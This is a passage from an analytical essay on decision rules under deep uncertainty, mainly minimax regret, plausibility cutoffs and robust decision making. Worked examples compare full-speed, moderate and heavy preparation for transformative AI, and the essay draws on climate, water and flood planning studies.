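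When both vast futures are on the list and are probable enough that the ordinary scenarios don't affect the comparison, heavy preparation has the highest expected value if the future it saves is more than twice as likely as the one it ruins. Full speed is best if the future that heavy preparation ruins is more than about 1.7 times as likely as the one it saves, and moderate preparation is best in between. People may be unable to judge this ratio with any confidence, but evidence about it can change which option has the highest expected value, whereas minimax regret recommends moderate preparation whatever the ratio is.

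### Limiting the stakes

An analyst can exclude such scenarios as implausible or limit how much a vast future counts. The table shows what three methods recommend.

| | Adding the future that preparation saves | Adding the future that preparation ruins | Adding both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary minimax regret | Heavy | Full speed | Moderate |
| Regret as a share of the benchmark | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
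| Stakes capped at 100 points | Heavy | Moderate | Moderate |
| Bounded payoffs, 50,000 and 60,000 as certain results | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Bounded payoffs, 50,000 and 60,000 as gambles | Heavy | Moderate | Moderate |

**Relative regret**, which RAND offers, measures regret as a share of the benchmark, so the size of a scenario doesn't matter. Moderate preparation falls 37.5 percent short of the best option in the future that preparation saves, just as it does in "safe only with preparation", so adding the vast future changes nothing. Using this measure means assuming that losing a third of a vast future is no worse than losing a third of an ordinary good one, and people who worry about the long term believe the opposite. Relative regret also gives trivial scenarios too much influence. Suppose heavy preparation has a payoff of 1 in the doom scenario and the other two strategies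 have 0. Their regret there is now 100 percent, while heavy preparation's largest regret is still 70 percent, so heavy preparation wins because of a single point in a nearly hopeless future.

**A cap on stakes** shrinks a scenario's payoffs proportionally so that the best and worst options differ by no more than a fixed amount. With a cap of 100, the payoffs in the future that preparation saves become 0 for full speed, 62.5 for moderate preparation and 100 for heavy preparation. Moderate preparation's regret there is 37.5, so heavy preparation still wins with a maximum regret of 35. With a cap of 90, moderate preparation's regret there falls to about 34, and it wins. The advice therefore depends on the cap, and there is no obvious reason to prefer 90 to 100. Capping each regret separately doesn't work, because full speed and moderate preparation would both hit a cap of 100 in that future,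 and with both vast futures on the list all three strategies would tie.

**Bounded payoffs** rest on the assumption that there is a limit to how good any outcome can be. One way to set this limit is to replace every payoff u with 100u/(u + 100), which turns 100 into 50 and 80,000 into 99.9 but never reaches 100. Diminishing returns without a limit are not enough to stop the vast future from deciding the advice. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them, and models this with a gentle curve that raises payoffs to the power 0.74. Applied to the AI table, that curve turns 80 into about 26 and 80,000 into about 4,250, so the vast future still has by far the largest payoff.

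With the bounded scale, the result depends on what the middle payoffs mean. If moderate preparation definitely leads to a future worth 50,000, its bounded payoff is 99.8, almost the same as heavy preparation's 99.9, and moderate preparation has the lowest maximum regret. But the 50,000, like the original 50, may instead be the expected value of a five-in-eight chance of 80,000, with disaster otherwise. The bounded payoff is then five-eighths of 99.9, or about 62, and moderate preparation's regret of 37 is well above heavy preparation's largest regret of 20. The second reading seems more natural for AI, since the usual worry is that too little safety work might fail completely, not that it would lead to a somewhat less valuable future.

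Bounding the payoffs affects expected value more than minimax regret. On the gamble reading, it raises the probability that the future preparation saves must have before expected value favors heavy preparation, from one in 12,000 to about 6 percent. Minimax regret with the same bounded payoffs recommends heavy preparation however unlikely that future is, as long as it is on the list of scenarios.

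## Can scenarios be screened for plausibility without bringing probabilities back?

Every list of scenarios leaves something out, because there is no limit to the futures people can imagine. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005), an essay on arguments about nanotechnology, Hansson points out that almost any action could start a social conflict that ends in war. Smith's *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* gives the example of a stranger who demands your wallet and threatens to order a nuclear strike if you refuse. Once the strike is on the list, minimax regret recommends handing over the wallet, because refusing could lead to billions of deaths and complying loses you only the wallet. Anyone who uses the rule therefore needs a plausibility cutoff to exclude scenarios too unlikely to count.

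### What a 5 percent cutoff does

The simplest cutoff is a number, t:

**Choose the option x that minimises the maximum, over all scenarios s with a probability of at least t, of [B(s) − u(x, s)].**

Suppose the threshold t is 5 percent. If "no transformative AI" has a 6 percent chance, the scenario counts in full, and moderate preparation has the lowest maximum regret. If its chance is 4 percent, the scenario is excluded, and heavy preparation does instead.

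Expected value has no such jump. It favours moderate over heavy preparation when:

**30 × p(no transformative AI) + 10 × p(safe without special effort) > 30 × p(safe only with preparation).**

The table below assigns doom a 10 percent probability and splits the rest equally between the two scenarios in which AI can go well. A negative number means that moderate preparation does better.

| Chance of no transformative AI | Heavy preparation's lead in largest regret, with a 5% cutoff | Heavy preparation's lead in expected payoff |
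|---|---|---|
| 25% | −5 | −1.0 |
| 6% | −5 | 6.6 |
| 4% | 10 | 7.4 |

A cutoff affects expected value much less than it affects minimax regret. Smith describes a method that drops outcomes below a threshold, rescales the remaining probabilities and then averages as usual. If we drop scenarios in the same way, heavy preparation's lead in expected payoff rises from 7.0 to about 8.9 when the chance of no transformative AI falls below 5 percent. The change is small because the scenario already had little weight. Under minimax regret, the scenario has as much influence at 5 percent as at 90 percent, but none once it falls below the cutoff.

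The cutoff also makes the advice depend on how finely scenarios are divided, a problem that minimax regret otherwise avoids. Copying a scenario doesn't change the rule's advice, but dividing it into variants divides its probability. Suppose the advisers split the 6 percent chance of no transformative AI into a technical dead end and a collapse in investment, at 3 percent each. Both variants now fall below the cutoff, so heavy preparation has the smallest maximum regret.

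Smith illustrates the problem with a homeowner who wants to drill into a wall. One local house in 10,000 has asbestos in its walls, half of it blue and half brown, and the homeowner ignores risks below one in 15,000. The risks of blue and brown asbestos each fall below that threshold, but their combined risk does not. Describing outcomes as finely as possible doesn't help, because with enough detail every outcome falls below the threshold and none are left to average. A relative threshold, which drops only outcomes much less likely than some other outcome, avoids dropping them all, but it drops nothing if the finely described outcomes are all about equally likely.

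Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls this kind of discounting "inescapably partition-sensitive". The discounting also makes people indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one when both are below the threshold. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, reject thresholds altogether, arguing that a threshold will either lead people to ignore things that nobody should ignore, such as a person's certain death, or be unusable by ordinary people with limited information.

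Smith is less worried that the threshold is arbitrary, because people can adjust it until the theory matches their judgements about particular cases. That may suit an individual, but it is less suitable for a government that adopted minimax regret because it wanted a clear-cut procedure, since whoever adjusts the threshold can change the result.

### Words instead of numbers

Listing only "plausible" or "credible" scenarios still relies on probabilities, because people have to compare each scenario's likelihood with some standard. Unlike a numerical cutoff, that standard can go unstated. Suppose two advisers agree that a future without transformative AI has a 5 percent chance. If one calls anything above 1 percent "plausible" and the other calls anything above 10 percent "plausible", they will disagree about whether to list it and may not notice why. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) note in *Tough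 enough?* that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change attaches an interval of probabilities to each of its likelihood terms. This makes the terms comparable by turning them back into numbers.

Hansson proposes two tests, meant to work without probabilities, for arguments that an action is good or bad merely because it could have some consequence.

- **Alternative effects:** Look for an opposite consequence of the same action that is no less plausible and at least as important. An adviser who lists a vast future that preparation saves would also have to consider one that preparation ruins.
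- **Alternative causes:** Ask whether the consequence is just as plausible without the action. Hansson rejects the argument that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor countries, because the same is true of any useful technology. Minimax regret already cancels such harms if the analyst enters them under every option.

These tests are a good defence against one-sided lists. Hansson takes care not to bring probabilities in "through the backdoor", and counts one consequence as no less plausible than another when nobody can tell them apart. But anyone applying the tests still has to compare likelihoods, at least roughly. The tests also don't settle whether to list "no transformative AI", since the advisers don't present that future as a consequence of any strategy.

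Smith suggests screening by abnormality instead. If a bus ride normally takes 20 minutes, it takes longer only when something interferes, such as a breakdown or roadworks. A lottery ticket can win without anything unusual happening, however many tickets there are. On this view, people may ignore outcomes that would need special explanation, but not outcomes that are merely improbable. Splitting an outcome into variants doesn't change the result, because a breakdown needs explaining whether or not we distinguish engine trouble from a flat tyre.

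It is harder to say what is normal for AI. Given recent progress, a century without transformative AI arguably needs an explanation, such as a war or a technical barrier. Someone who thinks most new technologies disappoint would say that transformative AI needs the explanation instead. This is much the same disagreement that people have about the probability of transformative AI, without the numbers.

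### Is an in-or-out judgement easier to make?

A defender of minimax regret can accept that screening requires some judgement of likelihood but argue that it requires much less than a full set of probabilities. Someone who puts "no transformative AI" at 20 percent and someone who puts it at 60 percent can agree to list it. In the worked example at the start, two people's probabilities led one to heavy preparation and the other to full speed. Neither gave any scenario less than 10 percent, so with a 5 percent cutoff they would keep the same list and get the same minimax-regret advice.

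This is an advantage when everyone's estimates are well above the cutoff, but it disappears when they fall on either side of it. People who put a scenario at 4 percent and 6 percent almost agree, yet they get opposite advice, and nobody can forecast a century precisely enough to know which estimate is right.

Expected value also requires less than the reply implies. To choose between moderate and heavy preparation, a government only has to judge which side of the inequality above is larger. One further comparison shows whether full speed is better. Screening also needs two judgements, because the advice depends on whether "no transformative AI" and "safe only with preparation" are each on the list. The expected-value comparisons depend on how much each strategy gains or loses, whereas the 5 percent line does not. Screening does save effort when there are dozens of scenarios and each one clearly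 belongs on the list or clearly doesn't.

### Sets of probability distributions

People who can't agree on one probability for each scenario may still agree on a range. The analyst can then collect every distribution that fits those ranges in a set, 𝒫, and minimise the worst-case expected regret:

**Choose the option x that minimises the maximum, over all distributions P in 𝒫, of the sum over scenarios of P(s) × [B(s) − u(x, s)].**

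This is the rule that Hayashi's axioms support, with ordinary minimax regret and expected value as its two extreme cases.

To see what happens to the jump, suppose doom stays at 10 percent, "safe only with preparation" ranges from 20 to 60 percent, and "no transformative AI" ranges from 0 to some upper limit c, with "safe without special effort" taking up the rest. Moderate preparation's expected regret peaks at 21, when safety is most likely to need preparation. Heavy preparation's peaks at 14 + 15c, when "no transformative AI" is at its upper limit. This peak is 14.9 if c is 6 percent and 14.6 if c is 4 percent, so the advice is heavy preparation either way. The advice switches to moderate preparation when c passes about 47 percent, but the two options' maximum expected regrets are equal at that point, so a small error there does little harm.

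But the advisers have to agree on the ranges, which affect the answer. If "safe only with preparation" ran from 10 to 50 percent instead, the switch would come at 20 percent. Halpern and Leung (2018), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, add that a set still has a sharp boundary between possible and impossible distributions. It is hard to explain why a 60 percent chance is possible and a 61 percent chance is not. The boundary affects the advice less here than a cutoff on scenarios does, because raising the limit from 60 to 61 percent adds only 0.2 points to moderate preparation's worst expected regret.

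### Giving each distribution a weight

Halpern and Leung's own proposal is to give each distribution a weight, α, between 0 and 1, with at least one distribution at 1. The expected regret under each distribution is multiplied by its weight before the maximum is taken:

**Choose the option x that minimises the maximum, over all distributions P in 𝒫, of α(P) × the sum over scenarios of P(s) × [B(s) − u(x, s)].**

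A sceptical adviser and a worried one might both put doom at 10 percent and "safe without special effort" at 20 percent. The sceptic gives "no transformative AI" 60 percent and "safe only with preparation" 10 percent, while the worried adviser gives them 10 and 60 percent.

| Expected regret | Sceptical adviser | Worried adviser | Largest, equal weights | Largest, sceptic's weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
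| Full speed | 8 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Moderate preparation | 8 | 20.5 | **20.5** | 20.5 |
| Heavy preparation | 25 | 7.5 | 25 | **12.5** |

Heavy preparation's figure falls as the sceptic's weight falls, and heavy preparation becomes the recommended option once the weight is below 0.82. The sceptic's view loses influence gradually rather than all at once at a threshold.

The weights can also change with evidence. Halpern and Leung start by giving every distribution a weight of 1. When new evidence arrives, they update each distribution by Bayes' rule, multiply its weight by the probability of that evidence under the distribution, and rescale the weights so that the largest is 1. Suppose AI capabilities improve rapidly for another year, and both advisers think this had a 40 percent chance if transformative AI never arrives and an 80 percent chance otherwise. The evidence had a 56 percent chance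 under the sceptic's distribution and a 76 percent chance under the worried adviser's, so the sceptic's weight falls to 56/76, or about 0.74. The largest weighted expected regret is now about 15 for heavy preparation and 21 for moderate preparation.

Halpern and Leung contrast this with an earlier method by Epstein and Schneider, which discards any distribution whose relative likelihood doesn't exceed a threshold. They call the threshold "somewhat arbitrary", and it would remove the sceptic's view all at once.

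Unlike an unweighted set, a weighted one requires someone to justify the starting weights, even if they are equal. Halpern and Leung also restrict their updating method to evidence from a stable process, such as repeated tosses of the same coin. In that case the weights shift towards the distributions closest to the truth, and the rule approaches expected value. The history of AI is a single sequence of events whose causes keep changing, so this convergence isn't guaranteed there. Even with weights, the rule's advice still depends on the menu of options.

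### Core and extreme scenarios

Anderson and Zachary suggest a version that needs no numerical probabilities. Planners choose a few core scenarios and attach extreme scenarios to each. They then allow only probability distributions in which an extreme scenario is no more likely than the core scenario it is attached to. Anderson and Zachary have in mind core scenarios like National Grid's Future Energy Scenarios, which describe different ways Britain might reach net zero by 2050.

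When a core scenario has one extreme, the worst allowed distribution for an option puts all the probability on the core or splits it evenly between the two. The regret that counts for the pair is therefore:

**the larger of R(core) and [R(core) + R(extreme)] / 2.**

Suppose the advisers add the earlier "slow change" scenario, in which the three strategies have regrets of 10, 0 and 20, and treat "no transformative AI" as the extreme version of it. They treat each of the other scenarios as separate.

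| Regret that counts | Slow change, with "no transformative AI" as its extreme | Safe without special effort | Safe only with preparation | Doom whatever we do | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 10 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Moderate preparation | 2.5 | 10 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Heavy preparation | 27.5 | 20 | 0 | 0 | **27.5** |

Heavy preparation wins even with "no transformative AI" still on the list. Removing that scenario would lower heavy preparation's largest regret from 27.5 to 20, compared with a drop from 35 to 20 under ordinary minimax regret. More generally, if the advisers let "no transformative AI" be up to k times as likely as slow change, moderate preparation would win only if k were greater than 2.

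Anderson and Zachary also show that this approach lets more scenarios affect the result. When the decision consists of n numbers and the costs are strictly convex, at most n + 1 groups of scenarios determine the result, but several scenarios within each group can contribute. They consider this an attractive compromise.

Saying that one scenario is no more likely than another is still a probability judgement, though only a comparative one. The choice of which scenarios count as extreme can also decide the result. If the advisers also classed "safe only with preparation" as an extreme version of "safe without special effort", moderate preparation's largest regret would fall to 20 and it would again be the recommended option. Many AI safety researchers would object to that label, and the method provides no way to settle the disagreement.

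### The charge against counting scenarios

Planners who avoid probabilities often use robust satisficing, which means choosing the option that does well enough across the widest range of futures. Robust decision making, the RAND method described earlier, usually defines "well enough" as having a small regret. Mogensen and Thorstad examine the objection that robust satisficing implicitly brings probabilities back, because comparing the widths of two ranges requires some measure of size.

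In 1972 Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta measured the robustness of a first step by the share of acceptable long-term plans that it kept open. They noted that this was equivalent to equal-weight averaging with a payoff of 1 for every acceptable result and 0 for every other. Counting the scenarios in which a strategy does well enough in the AI table also weights them equally. If a regret of 20 or less counts as good enough, each strategy passes in three of the four scenarios. If we list "safe only with preparation" twice, heavy preparation passes in four out of five and the others in three, so heavy preparation wins only because one scenario was counted twice.

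Some planners instead assess strategies across a set of probability distributions. Mogensen and Thorstad explain why measuring the size of such a set looks like assigning probabilities to probabilities. Savage had pointed out that anyone who assigns probabilities to distributions ends up with a single distribution. For example, someone who thinks the sceptical and worried advisers are equally likely to be right should put "no transformative AI" at 35 percent.

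Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply. A probability measure covers a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true. The distributions in a set may not be like that, because the evidence may not support any one of them as correct. In that case, a measure of how many distributions favour an option would not be a probability. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this will persuade, partly because planners often describe the probabilities as "unknown", as if there were a correct one to find. They also think the reply doesn't work for scenarios, because exactly one scenario will come true. The charge is therefore harder to answer for planners who count scenarios.

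This objection doesn't apply to minimax regret, which compares options by their largest regret and doesn't count scenarios. Judgments about likelihood enter earlier, when someone decides which scenarios to list.

Mogensen and Thorstad would also replace regret with a fixed standard, partly because an outcome can be catastrophic even if no available option could have prevented it. If a payoff of at least 45 is good enough, moderate preparation meets the standard in three AI scenarios and each of the other options does so in two. Adding the crash programme, which also meets it in two, does not change this. A fixed standard therefore stops unchosen options from affecting the result, but the result still depends on how many scenarios someone lists.

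### Starting from assumptions

The economist Charles Manski focuses on the assumptions behind the list of scenarios. Dominitz and Manski argue that the decision maker has to specify the possible states before applying any decision rule, and should derive them from credible assumptions and data. They warn against two errors. "Incredible certitude" means ruling out states without good grounds, which can make a sensible option look dominated. "Nihilism" means keeping states that credible information rules out, which can prevent a bad option from being discarded.

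Their example of election polls shows how assumptions can replace probabilities. Fewer than 2 percent of the people contacted may respond. Suppose half of those who respond support a candidate. With no assumption about the others, the candidate's true support could be anywhere from about 1 to 99 percent. Assuming the others are like the respondents gives exactly 50 percent, but this is hard to believe. Assuming the two groups differ by at most 5 points gives a range of about 45 to 55 percent. Each assumption yields a list of possible states without probabilities.

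Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. Dominitz and Manski therefore recommend trying a range of assumptions to see how the conclusions change. For the AI table, an adviser could report that moderate preparation has the lowest maximum regret if we assume nothing about whether transformative AI arrives, and that heavy preparation does if we assume it arrives this century. A minister could then examine the evidence for that assumption, such as whether AI systems will keep improving, without having to accept a cutoff hidden in the method.

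The minister would still have to decide whether the assumption was credible enough to act on. Dominitz and Manski admit that asking for a "credible" or "realistic" list doesn't remove the vagueness, because those words are vague too. Their law doesn't help the minister decide either, because keeping a scenario always requires a weaker assumption than dropping it. Applied alone, the law would keep the future without transformative AI on the list, but also the stranger's nuclear strike.

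## Do computer-generated scenarios remove the dependence on scenario choice?

Analysts who don't want to defend every scenario on a list can have a computer generate the scenarios. A model takes in assumptions, such as how fast AI improves and how well safety research works, and calculates the payoff of each option. Running it with many combinations of assumptions produces a scenario ensemble of hundreds or thousands of futures. But people still choose the model, which inputs to vary and the range of each input, and those choices can decide the advice just as a hand-picked list of scenarios can.

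### How robust decision making works

Robust decision making, the RAND method mentioned earlier, grew out of arguments in the 1980s about combat simulations. When Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in 1982, sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, because they said their models offered insight rather than predictions. The method that emerged uses a model only to work out what follows from different assumptions. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe this as running the analysis "backward". Analysts start with a plan and look for futures in which it fails, instead of predicting the future and then choosing a plan. With regret as the measure, the steps are:

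1. **Frame the decision.** The people involved agree on their goals, the options, the uncertain inputs, and a model that links them.
2. **Sample futures.** Analysts set a range for each uncertain input and draw hundreds or thousands of combinations, usually spread evenly across the ranges. They run the model for every option in every combination.
3. **Calculate regret.** Analysts do this for every option in every future.
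4. **Find where an option fails.** Analysts choose a limit, such as a regret of 30, and search for simple conditions that separate the futures where an option exceeds it from the rest. This step is called scenario discovery.
5. **Revise.** People use those conditions to improve the options or add new ones, and then repeat the process.

Some applications use a fixed standard instead of regret. In 2007 RAND helped a water agency in Southern California re-examine a plan that had ignored climate change. Analysts tested the plan in 200 futures and counted it as failing if it cost at least 20 percent more than the agency's best estimate. It failed in 120 of them. Of the six uncertain inputs, only a combination of three caused the failures: at least 10 percent less rain, at least a 3 percent drop in the rain reaching the region's aquifers, and unexpectedly large climate effects on imported water.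 The agency could then discuss that combination instead of all 200 futures.

The method can also expose a hand-picked assumption that decides the answer. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND ran a model with thousands of combinations of 17 inputs and varied that compensation from 0 to 100 percent of uninsured losses. The guarantee saved taxpayers money over most of the range, and almost any assumption other than zero would have reversed the agencies' conclusion.

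### Searching for the conditions of failure

The usual tool for scenario discovery is the Patient Rule Induction Method, which Friedman and Fisher published in 1999. It looks for a "box", a set of limits on a few inputs, that contains mostly failures. *REDS* (2019) describes the procedure. The computer starts with a box that holds every sampled future. It considers cutting a thin slice off the top or bottom of each input's range, and makes whichever cut leaves the highest share of failures in the box. It repeats this until few futures remain. The method is "patient" because each slice is thin, so one bad cut does little damage.

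Suppose an ensemble has 1,000 futures that vary only in how hard AI is to make safe and when transformative AI arrives. Moderate preparation fails in 200 of them, where difficulty is in the top 40 percent of its range and arrival is in the earliest half. If each cut removes a tenth of the futures in the box, the first round looks like this:

| Slice removed | Failures left in the box | Share of failures |
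|---|---|---|
| Easiest tenth | 200 of 900 | **22%** |
| Latest tenth | 200 of 900 | **22%** |
| Earliest tenth | 160 of 900 | 18% |
| Hardest tenth | 150 of 900 | 17% |

The computer cuts off the easy and late futures in turn. After 14 cuts, the box holds about 229 futures, including all 200 failures. One more cut would raise density, the share of futures in the box that are failures, from 87 to 94 percent. But it would leave out about six failures, which would lower coverage, the share of all failures that are in the box. Analysts therefore have to trade off density against coverage. They can then remove the futures in the first box and search the rest for a second box.

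The main alternative builds a decision tree that splits the futures into failures and successes. According to *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), trees often achieve better coverage and density, but studies have generally found the boxes more useful for policy analysis.

A box describes the sampled futures. The water plan failed in 120 of the 200 futures, but that doesn't mean it had a 60 percent chance of failing, because the analysts decided how to spread those futures. For the same reason, the share of failures inside a box isn't the probability of failure there.

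### Testing scenario neutrality

Many users of these methods assume scenario neutrality, meaning that results don't depend on how analysts generate the futures, as long as they sample evenly over a wide enough range. Several groups have tested this assumption, mostly on water problems.

In *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (2020), McPhail, Maier and colleagues used a standard teaching example in which a town decides how much pollution to release into a lake each year for a century. Five inputs are uncertain, including how quickly the lake removes pollution. They generated sets of futures in different ways and scored every policy with each set. The choice of futures strongly affected the policies' scores but had relatively little effect on their ranking.

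This is fairly reassuring, because advice depends on the order of the options. But McPhail and colleagues measured similarity with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of options and ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Ten options form 45 pairs, so if two sets of futures disagree only about which of the top two options is better, the correlation is still about 0.96, even though the winner is different. McPhail and colleagues also describe an earlier study of airport planning, in which a fixed plan beat an adaptable one when the futures covered a narrow range of demand and lost to it when they covered a wide range.

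*Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?* (2020), by Quinn and colleagues, examined drought in the Upper Colorado River Basin, where hundreds of users hold water rights. They built four sets of futures, based on the past century's records, reconstructions of the more distant past, climate projections, and a range wide enough to include all three. According to Eos, a magazine of the American Geophysical Union, the distribution of shortages and the factors worth monitoring could differ starkly between sets. The ranking of users by how well they could withstand drought also changed. Sampling each input independently is also an assumption, because it treats every combination as equally likely.

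Ciullo, Domeneghetti and colleagues (2022), in *Belief-Informed Robust Decision Making (BIRDM)*, looked at whether the best option changes. They modelled a one-in-500-year flood on the Po River in Italy, where engineers could raise the levees, strengthen them or do nothing. Nobody knows exactly how high the water must be before a levee breaks. Ciullo and colleagues sampled that level evenly, from the top of the levee down to 2 metres below it, and ran the model 4,500 times. They then tried 15 other beliefs about the breaking point without running the model again. For each run i, they divided its probability density under the new belief, f, by the density they had sampled from, h, and used the result as a weight:

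**chance of failure = (1/n) × the sum, over the runs that fail, of f(i) / h(i)**

A run counted as a failure if its damage exceeded the 75th percentile of damage in runs without any new measures. The flood reached five of the protected areas.

| Area | Best measure with even sampling | Best measure under the 15 beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strengthen | Strengthen, under all 15 |
| 2 | Strengthen | Raise, under all 15 |
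| 3 | Raise | Raise, under all 15 |
| 4 | Raise | Raise if levees are weak, do nothing if they are strong |
| 5 | Do nothing | Raise if levees are weak, do nothing if they are strong |

In the second area, the measure that looked best under even sampling was not best under any of the other beliefs. In the last two areas, the best measure depended on the belief, but the top two were only 2 percentage points apart under even sampling.

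Minimax regret would pass this test automatically, because new weights don't add or remove any runs, and this is an advantage over counting successes. But the rule depends heavily on where the ranges end. If engineers extended the range so that a levee could break 3 metres below its top instead of 2, the new runs could change the largest regret even if hardly anyone believed that levees were so weak.

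The largest regret in a sample may also be smaller than the largest regret possible within the ranges. Suppose a model has ten inputs and an option does worst when all ten are in the top tenth of their ranges. A random sample of 1,000 futures has about a one in ten million chance of including such a case. Analysts who use minimax regret with an ensemble therefore need to search for bad cases deliberately. In an early study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies, RAND researchers used a similar search to look for futures that would overturn their conclusions. The search program ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none.

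Geressu, Siderius and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios*, note that most measures of robustness are sensitive to the futures in which a system performs poorly, so a minority of unfavourable climate scenarios may strongly influence the results. Minimax regret is an extreme case, because under the conditions of Lemma 3 a few futures determine its choice however large the ensemble is. Geressu and colleagues used a computer to design ways of managing reservoirs in Tanzania's Rufiji basin for different groups of climate scenarios, and the best designs differed in important ways between groups. The choice of scenarios can therefore affect which options are considered as well as how they rank.

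If different sets of futures rank the options differently, *Guidance framework and software for understanding and achieving system robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2021) advises using judgement or accepting that nobody can identify the most robust option.

### One hundred climate models

The 2026 climate paper *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* applies minimax regret to an ensemble that varies the model itself. Its 100 states of the world combine five projections of population, economic growth and emissions, two climate models, two assumptions about when removing carbon dioxide from the air becomes feasible, and five estimates of the economic damage from warming. The researchers calculated the best path of emissions cuts for each state and used those 100 paths as the options.

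| Rule | When CO2 emissions reach zero |
|---|---|
| Smallest largest regret | 2050 |
| Smallest average regret | 2050 |
| Highest average welfare, with all 100 combinations equally likely | Nearly 30 years later |

Under the minimax-regret path, peak warming averages 2.2°C and ranges from 1.8 to 2.6°C, depending on which combination is true. Across all 100 paths, it averages 2.6°C and reaches 5°C.

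Fast cuts do best because cutting too little causes much more regret than cutting too much. On average, emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the ideal amount causes about four times as much regret as emitting 500 billion tonnes less. The largest regret from emitting too much is about 15 times the largest from emitting too little. The highest regrets come from the one damage estimate in which warming permanently slows economic growth instead of reducing output for a single year.

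The paper attributes the faster cuts to a shift from maximising expected welfare to avoiding regret, but this can't explain the second row of the table. Averaging regrets ranks a fixed list of options the same way as averaging payoffs, so the path with the smallest average regret also has the highest average welfare of the 100. The equal-weights path can differ from it, and reach zero later, because the researchers calculated it separately and did not add it to the list. If the search for the equal-weights path could consider all 100 paths and found the true optimum, adding that path to the list would give it the smallest average regret too. The 2050 date in that row would then result from which paths were on the list.

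Adding this path couldn't change the ranking of the other 100 under minimax regret, because regret is already measured against the best path for each combination. But its maximum regret could still be lower than any of theirs, and so could that of other paths nobody tried.

The ensemble also depends on which models had already been published. It includes five damage estimates but only two versions of the cost of cutting emissions, both based on the same model, because few others were available in a usable form. The researchers acknowledge this gap and suggest that better treatment of those costs could change the results substantially. If economists had published several models in which rapid cuts were extremely expensive, cutting too much would have caused more regret and the recommended cuts might have been slower.

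### From hand-picked AI futures to ensembles

People have chosen nearly all the scenarios in AI strategy by hand. Some are narratives, such as the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a detailed story with two endings. Others are short lists, such as the five scenarios for 2030 from Britain's Government Office for Science, including one in which AI disappoints, and the five in CFG's *AI Preparedness*. McPhail and colleagues note that scenarios people write together tend to be few and to cluster in parts of the range of possibilities, while sampling produces many and spreads them evenly. However, a narrative can include events that are hard to model, such as a change of government or a scandal at an AI company.

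AI governance seems a natural subject for ensembles. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes regulating AI as a problem of deep uncertainty, the kind of problem robust decision making is meant for. A 2026 proposal describes building such a model for AI policy think tanks, but its author knew of nobody doing it and thought existing work consisted mainly of probabilistic forecasts and a few illustrative scenarios.

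The proposal is for free software that generates tens of thousands of futures and that think tanks could adapt to test their own plans. One example is a crisis over Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made. China might block chip exports, block the supplies that the factories need, or invade. The factories might be destroyed, keep running under military protection, be captured intact by China, or stop because workers stay at home. The United States might or might not have taken each of three steps: building its own factories, stockpiling chips, and offering residence to Taiwanese engineers. These possibilities alone give 96 combinations, far more than anyone would write up as separate scenarios. A think tank could look for the combinations in which its plan fails and decide in advance how to respond.

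### What an AI ensemble could cover

Arrival date is the easiest input to vary. Suppose a model samples dates evenly, and each future then has the payoffs of whichever scenario it belongs to in the original AI table. A date after 2100 counts as "no transformative AI this century", and the sample includes all three of the other scenarios. The choice between moderate and heavy preparation then depends on where the range stops:

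| Arrival dates sampled | Share after 2100 | Moderate preparation's largest regret | Heavy preparation's largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 to 2076 | None | 30 | **20** |
| 2027 to 2101 | 1 in 75 | **30** | 35 |
| 2027 to 2126 | About 1 in 4 | **30** | 35 |

Ending the date range at 2076 has the same effect as deleting the scenario by hand, although it looks like a technical setting. Extending the range to 2101 fully restores the scenario. With a small sample, the result also depends partly on chance. A sample of 50 random dates between 2027 and 2101 would miss 2101 about half the time, and when it did, the advice would be to prepare heavily.

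Analysts can vary other quantities in the same way, such as how quickly AI speeds up its own development, how harmful delay is, and how productive safety research is. Gan's analysis already varies the last of these. An ensemble could show which combinations make moderate preparation fail, which could help advisers identify exactly where they disagree. For instance, two advisers might find they agree about arrival dates and differ only on whether safety problems are in the hardest 40 percent of the range.

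The range of outcomes a computer samples from is hard to set, because nobody knows how difficult AI might be to make safe. If heavy preparation's advantage over moderate preparation ranges from 0 to 30 points in futures where safety depends on preparation, minimax regret selects moderate preparation. If it ranges from 0 to 40 points, minimax regret selects heavy preparation. Sampling a million futures instead of a hundred wouldn't show which range is right.

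Whether anyone can solve the alignment problem, making advanced AI reliably pursue the goals people intend, is harder to handle with computer-generated scenarios. A computer can treat the problem as solvable in half of the futures and unsolvable in the rest, but the analyst made up that proportion. Minimax regret would ignore it, so the analyst would in effect have added two hand-picked scenarios to the list, one of them close to "doom whatever we do".

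Climate economists can at least draw on several published estimates of how warming affects economies. The RAND study of carbon taxes also required each of its 1,611 futures to reproduce the economic growth and energy use of 1950 to 2000, although their projected emissions for the middle of this century still differed by up to a factor of ten. Modelers of AI development could similarly require their scenarios to match past trends in computing power and in the length of tasks that AI completes. This check would constrain the assumptions about capabilities, but it would do little to test whether methods that work on today's systems will work on far more capable ones, because no record of such systems exists.

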